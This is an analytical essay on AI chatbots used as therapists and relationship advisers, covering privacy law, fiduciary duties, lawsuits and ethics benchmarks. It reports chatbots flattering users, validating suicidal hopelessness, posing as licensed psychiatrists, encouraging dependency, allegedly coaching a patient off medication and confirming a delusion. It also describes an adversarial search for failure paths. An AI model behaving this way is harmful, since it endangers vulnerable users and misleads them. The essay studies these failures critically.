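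Commonplace's *Break up with Your AI Therapist* recounts a milder case of this, in which a girlfriend of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had ChatGPT explain how awful his behaviour had been and gave him the explanation.

Futurism's *Poison Tongue* draws on interviews with more than a dozen people who blame chatbots for the end of their relationships. Several say their spouses had long conversations with ChatGPT and then suddenly accused them of abuse, which they deny. These accounts are one-sided too. Some of the accused may have been abusive, and ChatGPT may have helped their spouses see it.

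### What if the partner is abusive?

Suppose a woman tells an assistant that her boyfriend reads her messages, keeps her bank card and sulks for days whenever she sees her sister. He always apologises, and she wonders whether she is too sensitive. An assistant that refused to discuss him because he was absent would put his interests ahead of hers. She does not need his permission to understand her own life, and asking him for his side could put her in danger, though it is good advice in most quarrels.

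This is the best argument for letting assistants analyse third parties, and it justifies a great deal of such analysis. The assistant should tell her that reading her messages, controlling her money and punishing her for seeing her family are recognised signs of a controlling relationship, and it should tell her where she can get confidential help. It can do both without making a diagnosis.

Some clinicians argue that calling an abusive partner a narcissist helps women stop blaming themselves and recover. That may be true, but relying on the label can also mislead them. If an AI assistant says the man doesn't meet the diagnostic criteria, a woman may decide he isn't abusive. If it says he does, she may stay because she thinks he is ill and needs her.

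The assistant also cannot check her story. An abusive man could describe his girlfriend in the same words. If the assistant explained what controlling behaviour looks like and gave him a helpline number, he would gain little to use against her, but if it diagnosed her, he could send her a screenshot of the diagnosis.

### An answer without a diagnosis

In the messages the husband pasted, his wife cancels three meetings about the house at short notice and blames him each time. A bad reply would be: "These are classic narcissistic traits. She avoids responsibility and makes herself the victim."

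A better reply would be: "She cancelled three times and blamed you each time, which would frustrate most people. She may be stalling, dreading the meetings, or angry about something that isn't in these messages. I can't tell from them whether she has a personality disorder. You could offer two dates by email, and ask your lawyer to arrange the meeting if she cancels again. Has she ever frightened you, or controlled your money or who you see?"

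This reply takes his frustration seriously and describes what she did. Its practical advice makes sense whichever explanation is right, and its last question lets him say so if he is the one being abused. Steven Buchwald, who runs a New York counselling practice, advises users to ask for three interpretations of a situation instead of a ruling on who is right, according to Știrile ProTV's *ChatGPT, folosit tot mai des ca terapeut de cuplu*. The assistant can offer these interpretations without being asked.

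The answer has drawbacks for the husband. He wanted to know why his marriage failed, and perhaps to hear that it was not his fault. If his wife does have narcissistic personality disorder, he may spend months trying to reason with her when he would be better off giving up. He may also find the reply evasive and ask a less careful assistant instead.

He can still ask what narcissistic personality disorder is, and the assistant should explain it, since the information is widely available. He will probably then compare his wife with the list of symptoms himself. The assistant could add that a bitter separation makes many people seem selfish. He may reach the same conclusion as before, but he will know it is his own, and he will have no expert-sounding verdict to show her.

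### What do the law and the companies forbid?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the company more than the husband. It does not apply to purely personal or household activities, so he may discuss his wife in a private chat. He would lose this exemption if he published the result. The exemption does not cover the company that processes her messages for him. It also does not cover the employer, because hiring is not a household activity.

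The GDPR puts extra restrictions on the use of health data, which can include guesses about a person's health. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the extra protection for sensitive data covers information that reveals something sensitive only indirectly. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it added that the information need not be correct. An assistant's mistaken inference that the wife has a personality disorder could therefore count as health data about her. The company would need a specific legal exception to process it, such as explicit consent, which she has not given.

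A company that obtains someone's personal data from another person must normally tell them within a month, unless that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. An AI company could plausibly argue that it cannot identify and contact everyone its users mention. Notifying these people would also reveal what users had said in confidence. A wife would learn what her husband had asked, and an abusive boyfriend would learn that his girlfriend was looking for help. An employer profiling a job candidate cannot make either argument, because it already has the candidate's address and notifying her would not reveal anyone else's confidences.

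The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines apply the ban to job candidates but limit it to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. An employer may not use AI to look for anxiety in a candidate's face during a video interview, but the ban does not stop it from analysing her written posts. The Act also classes systems that evaluate job candidates as high-risk, so they will have to meet requirements on accuracy and human oversight once those provisions take effect.

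Defamation law offers the wife a remedy if a false statement damages her reputation. The husband risks a claim if he tells their friends that she has a personality disorder, though a court may treat "narcissist" as an insult or opinion rather than a statement of fact. A claim against the AI company would be harder to win. In 2025 a court in Georgia rejected a suit against OpenAI by Mark Walters, a radio host, after ChatGPT gave a journalist a false report that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had not believed it, and the court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

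The wife would have less to prove in a defamation suit than Goldwater did. According to *The Ethics of APA's Goldwater Rule*, he alleged that *Fact* knew its statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. American law requires public figures to prove this, while a private person can usually win by proving carelessness. But defamation law would not protect her from an accurate list of her fears, because truth is a defence.

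Developers can intervene before any of this reaches a court. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, forbid customers to use its services to classify people by their behaviour or personal traits, including by profiling them or inferring sensitive attributes. Read literally, this covers the employer's request and probably both of the husband's. But the rule applies to users, and a user who breaks it may still get an answer. The fiancé in Dupré's article began using ChatGPT for his analyses before the 2025 revision, so his case does not show what ChatGPT would tell him now. Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists privacy among the values Claude should weigh, which leaves more to the model's judgment than OpenAI's rule does.

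## Who would owe these duties when the adviser is an AI system?

A therapist hears her client's confidences, gives the advice, collects the fee and answers for her mistakes. With an AI system, these roles fall to different parties. If a therapist exploits the husband's attachment to her, she can lose her licence and her savings. Clara, his AI companion, has no licence and no money to compensate him. The company behind Clara has money, but nobody there has met him, and perhaps nobody has read anything he typed.

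### Model, developer or deployer?

Suppose one company, the developer, trained the language model, and another, the deployer, built the Clara app on it. The developer decided how readily the model flatters people and how it responds to talk of suicide. The deployer wrote Clara's personality and decides what the app remembers, what it costs and when it sends notifications. OpenAI fills both roles for ChatGPT. Clara's model produces the words that help or hurt the husband, but it chose neither its training nor its instructions, and it has nothing a court could take away.

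Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law can hold someone responsible for a chatbot's conduct without treating the chatbot as a person. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, they separate status (whether something is a legal person) from attribution (how the law assigns intent and responsibility). A court could treat a chatbot's act as intentional for one legal purpose and hold a company responsible for it, without giving the chatbot any rights. The court would still have to decide which company was responsible and what duties that company owed.

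### Information fiduciaries

Most proposals build on the idea of an "information fiduciary", which the legal scholar Jack Balkin introduced in 2014 and developed in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015). According to the definition quoted in Haupt's *Platforms as Trustees* (2020), an information fiduciary is a person or business that takes on special duties about the information it obtains through a relationship. Balkin argued that Facebook should owe its users care, confidentiality and loyalty, as a doctor owes patients, because it knows a great deal about them and they depend on it and can't see what it does. American companies can challenge limits on their use of information as limits on free speech, but Balkin thought courts would allow somewhat more regulation of a company that was a fiduciary.

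Ian Kerr made a similar suggestion in 2001, and the law professor Daniel Solove did so in 2004, according to Solove's account on TeachPrivacy. But Balkin's version attracted politicians. Pozen (2019) writes in *Balkanization on Balkinization* that more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced a bill based on it in December 2018, and that even Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sounded supportive.

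The best-known criticism is Khan and Pozen's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. They object first that Facebook's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users. Facebook also has little reason to put users first while advertisers are its only paying customers. They add that Facebook is not much like a doctor. A doctor needs a patient's secrets to treat him, but Facebook could connect people without tracking them across the internet. Patients also broadly understand what they are agreeing to, whereas surveys suggest that over two-thirds of Facebook's users did not know it collected data to classify their interests.

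Tuch (2020), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, answers the point about shareholders. Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, requires directors to pursue profit within the law. A director who ordered a factory to dump waste illegally could not defend herself by showing that it raised the share price. If the law required Facebook to be loyal to users, a director who intentionally broke that duty could likewise be liable. Tuch also points out that financial companies have long owed duties to customers while having shareholders.

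Tuch is right about the legal conflict, but a company bound by a duty can still look for the cheapest way to comply, and the vaguer the duty, the easier this is. In *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries*, Piety agrees with Khan and Pozen that supporters of the idea are "a bit fuzzy" about how a company would reconcile its duties, and Tuch concedes that supporters need to be more specific.

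Khan and Pozen also fear that the idea will displace stronger regulation. After making Facebook a fiduciary, legislators might feel they had dealt with the company and leave its market dominance and advertising business alone. This is a prediction about politics, so defining loyalty better can't refute it.

Some of these objections are weaker against AI assistants. The husband wants advice about his marriage, and an assistant can't give it unless he describes the marriage. Many users also pay for a subscription, so advertisers are not the only customers. But the husband probably understands the arrangement no better than Facebook's users understood theirs.

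### Can designers build loyalty in?

A company could try to make its assistant loyal without waiting for a court to require it. Benthall and Shekman describe earlier work by Anthony Aguirre and colleagues on assistants such as Alexa and Siri, which may seem to act for their users while serving someone else. A loyal assistant would have no conflicts of interest or would clearly indicate them, and its makers would disclose what they designed it to maximise.

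Benthall and Shekman turn the idea into a procedure. The designer first establishes what the system is for and whose interests it must serve, then works out what those interests are. Only after that should the designer try to align the system with them and check it against good practice in the field. With a million users, the designer also has to combine conflicting interests. A livelier Clara might cheer up one man and keep another awake. Fiduciary law allows a trustee to treat beneficiaries differently, but not to let her own interest influence how she treats them. By analogy, the company could make Clara livelier because most users benefited, but not because the users who stayed awake spent more.

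The procedure is for organisations that already have fiduciary duties, such as a clinic that offers a chatbot to its patients. Benthall and Shekman take no position on whether a company like Clara's should have those duties. A company that adopted the procedure voluntarily could drop it if its profits fell.

### Risky agents without intentions

Many legal rules depend on what a defendant intended, and a chatbot has no intentions in the human sense. A company might escape liability by replacing people with software. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose using objective standards instead. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or compare its conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. The people and companies that use the program would be responsible for it,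 much as an employer is for its staff.

They add that nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a person with a program. A clinic that replaces a therapist with a chatbot owes its clients as much as before, including the highest standard of care when the work is that of a fiduciary. If several companies contribute, such as one that trains the basic model, one that adapts it and one that offers it to the public, each company's duty depends on its part.

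This works well for the clinic but leaves Clara's position unclear, because no therapist ever worked for Clara's company, so there is no human role whose duties Clara could inherit. Objective standards are also better suited to judging care than loyalty. A court can compare what Clara said about suicide with what a competent adviser would have said. But the trustee who bought into her own hotel was disloyal because of her reason for choosing it, and a program has no comparable reason of its own. To find the conflict of interest, a court would have to look at the people who decided what the program should maximise.

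### When would the duty begin?

In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026), Marks criticises Ayres and Balkin for assuming that some AI systems do fiduciary work without explaining how to tell which. He wants courts to examine how a company designs and markets a system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how people actually rely on it.

The new element is how the system presents itself, because unlike an ordinary product, it can make promises its maker never made. Suppose a meal-planning app learns that the husband is getting divorced and tells him that it will always look out for him. The company advertised recipes, but on Marks's account the app's own words could help create a fiduciary duty. Marks describes a spectrum that runs from systems that companies sell as, for example, therapists or advisers to systems that users credit with an authority the systems never claimed.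 The duties cover only what the system took on, so the meal planner would not owe the husband the duties of a lawyer.

Lange asks whether the developer has undertaken to act in the user's interest, which it can do through design as well as in words. Lange judges the strength of that undertaking by what the system is for, how much it invites people to disclose and personalise, and how long it is meant to keep them using it. Once the undertaking is strong enough, the developer owes all four duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and a stronger undertaking makes each more demanding. Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant will ordinarily qualify if someone uses it for months, gives it custom instructions and entrusts it with personal details. That probably describes the assistant the husband writes to at one in the morning. Marks might need to know more about what the assistant had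 claimed to be.

Marks and Lange both hold a company responsible instead of the model, and neither would let the company disclaim the duty in its standard terms. Marks chooses the deployer, because it put the system in front of a vulnerable person. Lange assigns each duty to whoever has the relevant control, so the developer could owe loyalty when it sets the goals of training, while the deployer owes care in monitoring the app. He leaves open what happens when someone runs a freely available model on their own computer. According to Forkast, a Stanford policy brief from August 2026 would also place fiduciary duties on both developers and deployers.

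Lange's allocation fits the facts better, because a deployer that rents a model may not know what the developer trained it to maximise. Marks's allocation is easier for the user, who knows the name of the app but probably not who trained the model inside it. The law could combine them by letting the husband sue the deployer and the deployer recover its losses from the developer.

Marks answers one of Khan and Pozen's objections. He argues that information fiduciaries failed because platforms lacked a defined purpose, and users neither delegated anything to them nor trusted them as they would an adviser. AI companies, he says, cultivate all three. Lange does more to answer the charge of vagueness, because he lists measures a company could take, but his test of loyalty is still imprecise. At one point he says it forbids acting on commercial factors only where this "exclusively" trades users'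 interests against the developer's. Almost every feature that keeps people talking also gives them some pleasure, so a company could claim that nothing it did was exclusively for its own benefit.

Neither gives companies a financial reason to be loyal, beyond the risk of being sued. Lange presents his account as an addition to regulation and warns that companies might adopt a few of his measures and claim to have complied. Khan and Pozen's concern was that legislators would treat a fiduciary duty as enough, and Lange's caveats do not prevent that.

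### A warmer Clara

As an invented example, suppose Clara's company trains its own model and tests a warmer version. It randomly assigns 100,000 people to the new version and 100,000 to the current one. After three months, 62,000 people in the first group are still paying, compared with 55,000 in the second. The company also surveys everyone, including those who have left, and 6,000 people in the first group say they no longer need to talk to other people, compared with 4,000 in the second. At $10 a month, the warmer version brings in an extra $70,000 a month and makes 2,000 more people dependent.

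The company has a conflict of interest whatever it decides, because it has to weigh the harm to 2,000 people against the benefit to everyone else while $70,000 a month depends on the answer. Loyalty does not require it to reject the warmer version just because that version is profitable, and many of the other 94,000 people may be happier with it. On Lange's account, the company breaches its duty if it puts its interest in retention ahead of users' interests when it chooses, even if nobody turns out to be harmed.

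Care requires the company to find out about the 2,000 people. If it had measured only retention, the trial would have looked like a success. No user could have discovered the problem, because each sees only his own conversations, in which Clara is simply nicer. Lange therefore treats a failure to investigate as a breach in itself. The company should also check whether the warmer model gives worse answers, as Ibrahim's team found in their experiments, and whether the harm falls mainly on people who have just been bereaved or divorced. But the company has to watch its users more closely to find the loneliest ones, and it could use a list of those people to sell them things.

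Candour requires the company to tell users before it changes Clara, in words they can understand: "In our trial, more people who used this version stopped wanting to talk to anyone else." A warning at sign-up would do little because, as Lange points out, people forget it or assume that the present conversation is an exception. Clara therefore has to be candid too, and should not promise the husband that it will always be there if the company may withdraw it in the spring.

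The company has a further reason to decide before it releases the warmer version. If it later makes Clara cooler because it thinks this is better for users, Lange would object that they never authorised it to redesign their companion around its own idea of what is good for them. He would expect a stronger justification and, where possible, a setting that lets each user choose.

### What if engagement is the training target?

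A fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest if she can, neutralise it if she can't, and stop acting as a fiduciary if she can do neither. Clara's company can't eliminate its interest in retention while it depends on subscriptions. To neutralise it, Lange would separate the staff responsible for retention from those who shape Clara's behaviour, have outsiders review the training, record the reasons for decisions and make named people accountable for them.

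These measures work best when the conflict affects a person's judgment. A financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, so her firm could pay her a salary instead. An AI model's conflict can be built in during training, when a company scores the model's replies and adjusts it to produce more of whatever scores well. If the score includes whether people come back, the model will drift towards replies that bring them back, including some that make them lonelier. The staff may never have decided to make users lonely, so an outsider reviewing their decisions would need to look at how they chose the score.

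The company therefore has to take retention out of both the score and the choice of which version to release. If it trains ten versions without using retention and then releases the one that retains the most people, the selection brings back the same pressure. User ratings are not a safe replacement, because people rate flattery highly. Lange treats reliance on ratings as a question of competence at first. It becomes disloyal when a company knows that the ratings are misleading and does nothing because a correction would reduce engagement.

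A company could remove much of the conflict by using retention figures only in its accounts, and not in training or in choosing between versions, though its managers would still know roughly which version made money. Lange concludes that if a company can't separate engagement from training, it must stop the conflicted activity. In Clara's case, the company would have to stop optimising for engagement but could keep the app running. It would then need another measure of success, and a good one is hard to find, since a man who has given up his friends for Clara may report that he has never been happier.

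### What are families suing for now?

No court had recognised an information fiduciary under judge-made law when the LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* discussed the question in response to Khan and Pozen. The best-known lawsuits against chatbot companies rely mainly on product liability, which makes companies pay for injuries caused by defective designs or inadequate warnings, and on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Sen's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* describes three of these lawsuits.

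| Lawsuit | What the family alleges | Main legal theories | Position in early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | An intimate relationship with a chatbot contributed to the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, 14 | Defective design, failure to warn | Settled |
| Raine v. OpenAI | ChatGPT endorsed the suicidal thoughts of Adam Raine, 16, and failed to respond properly | Product liability, wrongful death | Pending with other cases; OpenAI denies responsibility |
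| Wan v. OpenAI | ChatGPT helped Bowen Wan, 31, stop her epilepsy drug and hide this from her doctors | Product liability, wrongful death, unlicensed practice of medicine | Filed on 27 October 2026 |

*Garcia* went furthest. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed the claims about design and warnings to proceed, and was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Lawyers disagree about whether the judge also decided that the chatbot was a product. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the judge treated it as one because the claims concerned its design. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written for the defence, maintains that the question remained open. The ruling decided only whether the case could continue, and the case settled before any court ruled on the merits.

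*Raine* is one of 12 cases that a San Francisco court agreed to coordinate in February 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' account of eight of them, five of which involve deaths. In four, the families also argue that OpenAI was negligent because it violated California's criminal ban on deliberately helping or encouraging a suicide. They must therefore show whose intention counts when software wrote the messages, which is the problem Ayres and Balkin identified.

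Wan's parents argue, in effect, that OpenAI protected itself from publishers more firmly than it protected their daughter, which is close to an accusation of disloyalty. Under OpenAI's rules for its models, users cannot override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but the guidance on medical advice has less authority. According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the complaint argues that OpenAI therefore "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026) adds that the New York Times reviewed her messages and counted at least 158 in which she worried about reducing the drug. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that it involved an older model. It had not yet answered in court, and nobody has proved that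 ChatGPT's advice caused her death.

Product liability requires an injury, so most of the 2,000 people who became dependent on Clara would have no such claim. Mondaq reports that in December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed a gambling-addiction case against DraftKings because state law required a physical injury. A claim for breach of loyalty would not require an injury, and a court could order the company to give up the extra $70,000 a month.

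But product liability may help people to whom the company owes no loyalty. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. She was not the user in those conversations, so a fiduciary duty to users would not have covered her. Her estate is suing OpenAI in California state court, and his estate is suing in federal court. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, a federal judge allowed both suits to continue in April 2026, but he ruled only on procedure.

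In the coordinated cases, OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software based service", not a product. If the courts agree, the product liability claims may fail, though negligence could still apply. The argument is risky for OpenAI because lawyers, doctors and therapists also provide services, and Marks would next ask what kind of service ChatGPT had led people to expect.

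## Which professional norms still work for software with millions of users?

Professional codes were written for human practitioners and rest on assumptions about how people train, work and get into trouble. Many of these assumptions do not apply to Clara, the husband's AI companion.

### What a therapist's rules take for granted

Before the husband's therapist could see clients on her own, she had to finish a degree, practise under a supervisor and pass an exam. If she exploits him, the licensing board can end her career. Zainab Iftikhar, a computer scientist at Brown University, says human therapists and AI counsellors both make mistakes, and she sees this oversight as the difference between them (quoted in HealthDay, 2026).

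Other safeguards come from how therapists work. The husband's therapist ends each session after fifty minutes because another client is waiting, so he has to manage without her until next week. She is only his therapist, not also his lawyer and tax adviser, so both of them know which rules apply. If he doubts her advice, he can ask another therapist who trained somewhere else and has never spoken to her.

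Clara has no set hours and can switch from playing a lover to giving tax advice in a single message. A court can make the company pay, but probably nobody who works there will feel the penalty the way a suspended therapist would.

Software also has some advantages over a therapist. A therapist may write half a page of notes on a session, whereas the company can keep every word, so an auditor could check the records from a particular night last March to see whether Clara pleaded with users to stay. The auditor would need access to those records, though, and users may not want anyone to read the confidences in them. A model also doesn't get tired, while a therapist may be less patient on a Friday afternoon. The model's answers still vary because they are generated partly at random, but every user gets the same model with the same tendencies. If the company finds a bad one, it can correct every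 copy at once.

### One flaw, a million people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. OpenAI looks for attachment that comes at the expense of people's relationships, well-being or obligations, so the figure is closer to a measure of dependency than of fondness. The post does not give the number of users, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said earlier that month that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. MedBound Times' *Over a Million ChatGPT Users Discuss Suicide Each Week, Reveals OpenAI Report* makes a similar calculation for the 0.15% of users who showed signs of planning suicide.

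A busy therapist might see 25 clients a week. If clients became attached at the same rate as ChatGPT's users, 27 such therapists would have about one attached client between them. The rate is probably higher in therapy, since many clients arrive in distress and therapy itself encourages attachment. But one company's product has 1.2 million attached users, and it would take 48,000 fully booked therapists to see that many people in a week.

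The estimate is rough because, as with police referrals, even a low error rate produces many false alarms among so many users. One wrong flag per thousand users would account for 800,000 of the 1.2 million. OpenAI acknowledges accepting some false positives to catch more real cases, and it has probably missed some people too. The figure also does not show that ChatGPT caused the attachment.

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company estimates that the update cut replies that fell short of its standards on emotional reliance by about 80%. In a separate test on difficult conversations, clinicians found 42% fewer poor replies from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote the standards and ran the tests, and the clinicians agreed with one another only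 71% to 77% of the time. But even a much smaller improvement would be remarkable in a profession. A licensing board that wanted 48,000 therapists to stop encouraging dependency would have to issue guidance, arrange training and wait years for habits to change.

Mistakes in software also spread fast. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o and withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter users too much. When a therapist picks up a bad habit, only her own clients suffer. For software, punishing individual mistakes therefore matters less than testing a new version before release, giving it to a small share of users first, and being able to reverse it.

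### How do models measure up to professional codes?

The evidence is more limited than Brown University suggested when it announced in *New study* (2025) that chatbots "systematically violate" ethical standards for mental health practice. For *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues spent 18 months observing seven trained peer counsellors, who held 110 practice sessions with models they had instructed to use cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people question unhelpful thoughts. Three licensed psychologists then judged 27 simulated sessions, which the researchers created by having a model write the counsellor's replies in public transcripts of real counselling. The clients had been talking to a human, so they could not react to what the model wrote.

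The researchers sorted the problems into 15 ethical risks, which they related to professional standards such as the American Psychological Association's. One client believed that her father wished she had never been born. The model's reply described this as a heavy burden, and all three psychologists thought the reply had reinforced a belief it should have questioned. In another session, a lonely, depressed client received a reply that the model was "unable to provide the help that you need", with no crisis line.

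Some of the 15 risks are more debatable. The practitioners considered it deceptive for a model to say "I understand", because it has no self that could understand. But a counsellor who avoided all such phrases would seem cold, and the paper cites evidence that low empathy weakens the relationship therapy depends on. The study was also qualitative, so it identifies kinds of failure without measuring how common they are, and the models it used (from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3) are now old.

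Harm can also build up over a conversation in which each reply looks acceptable. *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) examined three small open-source mental health chatbots. When asked directly about suicide, the chatbots gave suitable crisis information 85% to 92% of the time. The researchers then had another model play patients, some of whom only hinted at suicidal thoughts, while a search program steered the conversations towards failure. They found 67 distinct paths to failure. The most common type was a spiral of validation, in which the chatbot kept sympathising as the patient grew more hopeless. In one example, the chatbot replied "That exhaustion is valid" to a patient who had come to see no point in continuing.

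The number 67 is not an estimate of how often real users would encounter a failure, because the program was searching for failures. The patients were simulated, and three practitioners reviewed only 12 of the transcripts. But the result is a good reason to test whole conversations as well as single replies. OpenAI has since worked on recognising risks that become clear only over time, which it calls a difficult, long-term challenge.

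Specialised training does not guarantee better conduct. *PsychEthicsBench* (Shen, Fong and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 small open models on principles from Australian codes for psychologists and psychiatrists. Llama 2 got 49% of the multiple-choice questions entirely right, while MentaLLaMA, a version adapted for mental health, got 21%. In longer answers, some models posed as mental health professionals, and one claimed to be "a psychiatrist in Australia".

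Tests of what a model writes can cover only part of a professional code, because some rules, such as those about accepting gifts, concern what a practitioner does. Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026), in *TenetBench*, read 745 clauses from professional codes and judged that a text alone could violate only 155 of them, about one in five. They then asked models, much as a careless professional might, to write texts that would violate such clauses in Russian codes. In 11 of the 14 combinations of model and settings, the model complied with most of these requests, usually without a warning. An assistant can therefore help a therapist break her professional code without either of them mentioning the code.

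### Are 41 opinions better than one?

The husband can consult several AI systems in an evening, which looks like an easy way to get a second opinion. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked 41 models for recommendations in 19 cases, ranging from depression to a recent bereavement. They wrote three versions of each case, as a clinician, a relative and the patient might describe it, and collected 35,055 answers.

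The models largely agreed with one another. They recommended dialectical behaviour therapy for borderline personality disorder in 98.5% of the relevant answers, and cognitive behavioural therapy for generalised anxiety in 92.5%. Both are established treatments, so the models may have been right. But their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two therapists who trained separately, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text. When asked about apps, models recommended Headspace and Calm, two commercial meditation apps, for all 19 cases, including a first episode of schizophrenia.

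Only 11% of the answers said that the model was an AI, was not a doctor or was not qualified to give medical advice. Twenty-one of the models said so in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did in about 90%. Far more answers, 85%, advised seeing a professional. That figure may be too high, because the researchers counted with a model that found more such advice in a sample of answers than human checkers did. Telling someone to see a professional is more useful than a disclaimer, since most users already know that a chatbot is not a doctor.

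The researchers also found a problem that resembles the one in *Canterbury*, the case about what doctors must disclose. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that American regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked only what it would recommend, the model suggested the drug in 92% of answers to clinicians and 18% of answers to patients. When patients asked specifically about medication, the figure rose to 79%, so a patient who did not know that a drug existed would often not hear of it. The wording may explain some of this gap, because the clinicians' descriptions always named the disorder and the patients' often did not. Caution with a stimulant is also reasonable, but a model could mention the drug and tell the patient to discuss it with a doctor.

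Flathers and colleagues tested the models without the instructions and safety systems that companies add to consumer products, so the husband might get different answers from an app.

### Patients who are not typical

In *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025) argue that an answer can suit most people and still be dangerous for a psychiatric patient. Their example is a man who writes, "The cartel is after me. What should I do?" Most people who wrote this would need advice about contacting the police or hiding. But if the man has untreated paranoid schizophrenia, the same advice could strengthen his delusion. A psychiatrist might acknowledge his fear without endorsing the belief, gently question it or change the subject. She would base that choice partly on his history and manner, while a model may have only his message.

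A developer could train a model on conversations with paranoid patients, but some patients are unusual even within that group. Garcia and colleagues describe someone whose paranoia flares up when a routine breaks down. A snowstorm has closed the only shop, the patient fears running out of medication, and the partner who usually helps is stranded at work. Suggesting a call or message to the partner would be sensible for many anxious people, but it reminds this patient of being alone.

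Garcia and colleagues offer an argument rather than an experiment. Developers have made some progress on the first problem. In OpenAI's published example of its updated model, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and the model calmly replies that no aircraft can do that. A user's belief that a cartel is pursuing him is harder to handle, because cartels do pursue people. A model trained to doubt such claims could fail a man in real danger, and it would repeat that mistake with others like him.

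Garcia and colleagues propose certifying a chatbot in stages. The chatbot would first support people with mild depression or anxiety under close clinical supervision, then people with related conditions, and only later the public, for uses that had already passed testing. Monitoring would continue, and a change to the model could lead to a new review or the loss of approval. This is more like approving a drug than licensing a therapist, and it suits software better because an update can change a model overnight. The process would also be slow, and Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that the patient in the snowstorm could not have seen a therapist either.

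### Who may call it therapy?

Since August 2025, Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act has barred anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

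It is unclear how far this law applies to general-purpose assistants. Its definition of therapy includes services that improve someone's mental health, which might cover a long conversation with ChatGPT about the husband's panic attacks. But the law exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy, and OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a therapist. The law applies most clearly to apps that advertise AI therapy, even those that clinicians helped design. The husband could therefore lose access to such an app and take the same problem to an assistant that was not designed to help with it.

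Other states focus on what a product claims to be. A 2025 Nevada law forbids AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental health care. Since January 2026, California has forbidden AI products from using titles or phrases that suggest a licensed health professional is providing the care. Iftikhar and colleagues describe a product that such rules fit well, a Character.AI character called Therapist that claimed to be a licensed counsellor. It had taken part in more than 40 million conversations. Users were told in small print to treat everything it said as fiction.

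Rules about professional titles are easy to justify, because nobody benefits from wrongly believing that software is licensed. But they do little to prevent bad advice, because a company can rename its "therapist" chatbot a "wellbeing guide" without changing the conversations.

### Whose interests do the codes protect?

Professions write their codes partly to protect themselves. In the early 1970s Lewis and Ruth Goldfarb wanted to buy a house in Virginia, where only a lawyer could legally check the seller's title. They could not find one who would charge less than the minimum fee on the local bar association's list. The state bar's ethics opinions treated habitually charging less than the listed fees as a sign of misconduct. The Supreme Court ruled in *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975) that the arrangement was illegal price-fixing.

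Licensing laws for AI therapy, such as Illinois's, may protect people from bad treatment, but they also protect therapists from a cheap competitor. Some people who cannot afford a therapist will go without help if the apps disappear, so for them the apps should be compared with no help at all.

One way to assess a rule is to ask who it disadvantages. The duty to end unnecessary treatment costs therapists fees, and the ban on sex with clients restricts the people who adopted it, so self-interest does not easily explain either rule. If a rule mainly restricts competitors, we need separate evidence that those competitors do harm. Laws against unqualified surgeons also restrict competition and are plainly worth having, so this test is not conclusive. But it suggests that the rules against exploiting clients are a safer model for AI than the rules about who may practise.

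### One assistant, several roles

A husband asks an assistant to draft an email that will get him the house, and then asks whether he is treating his wife fairly. The first request is one for a lawyer, who would be expected to take his side, and the second is one for a marriage counsellor, who would not. If he consulted both, each would know which rules to follow.

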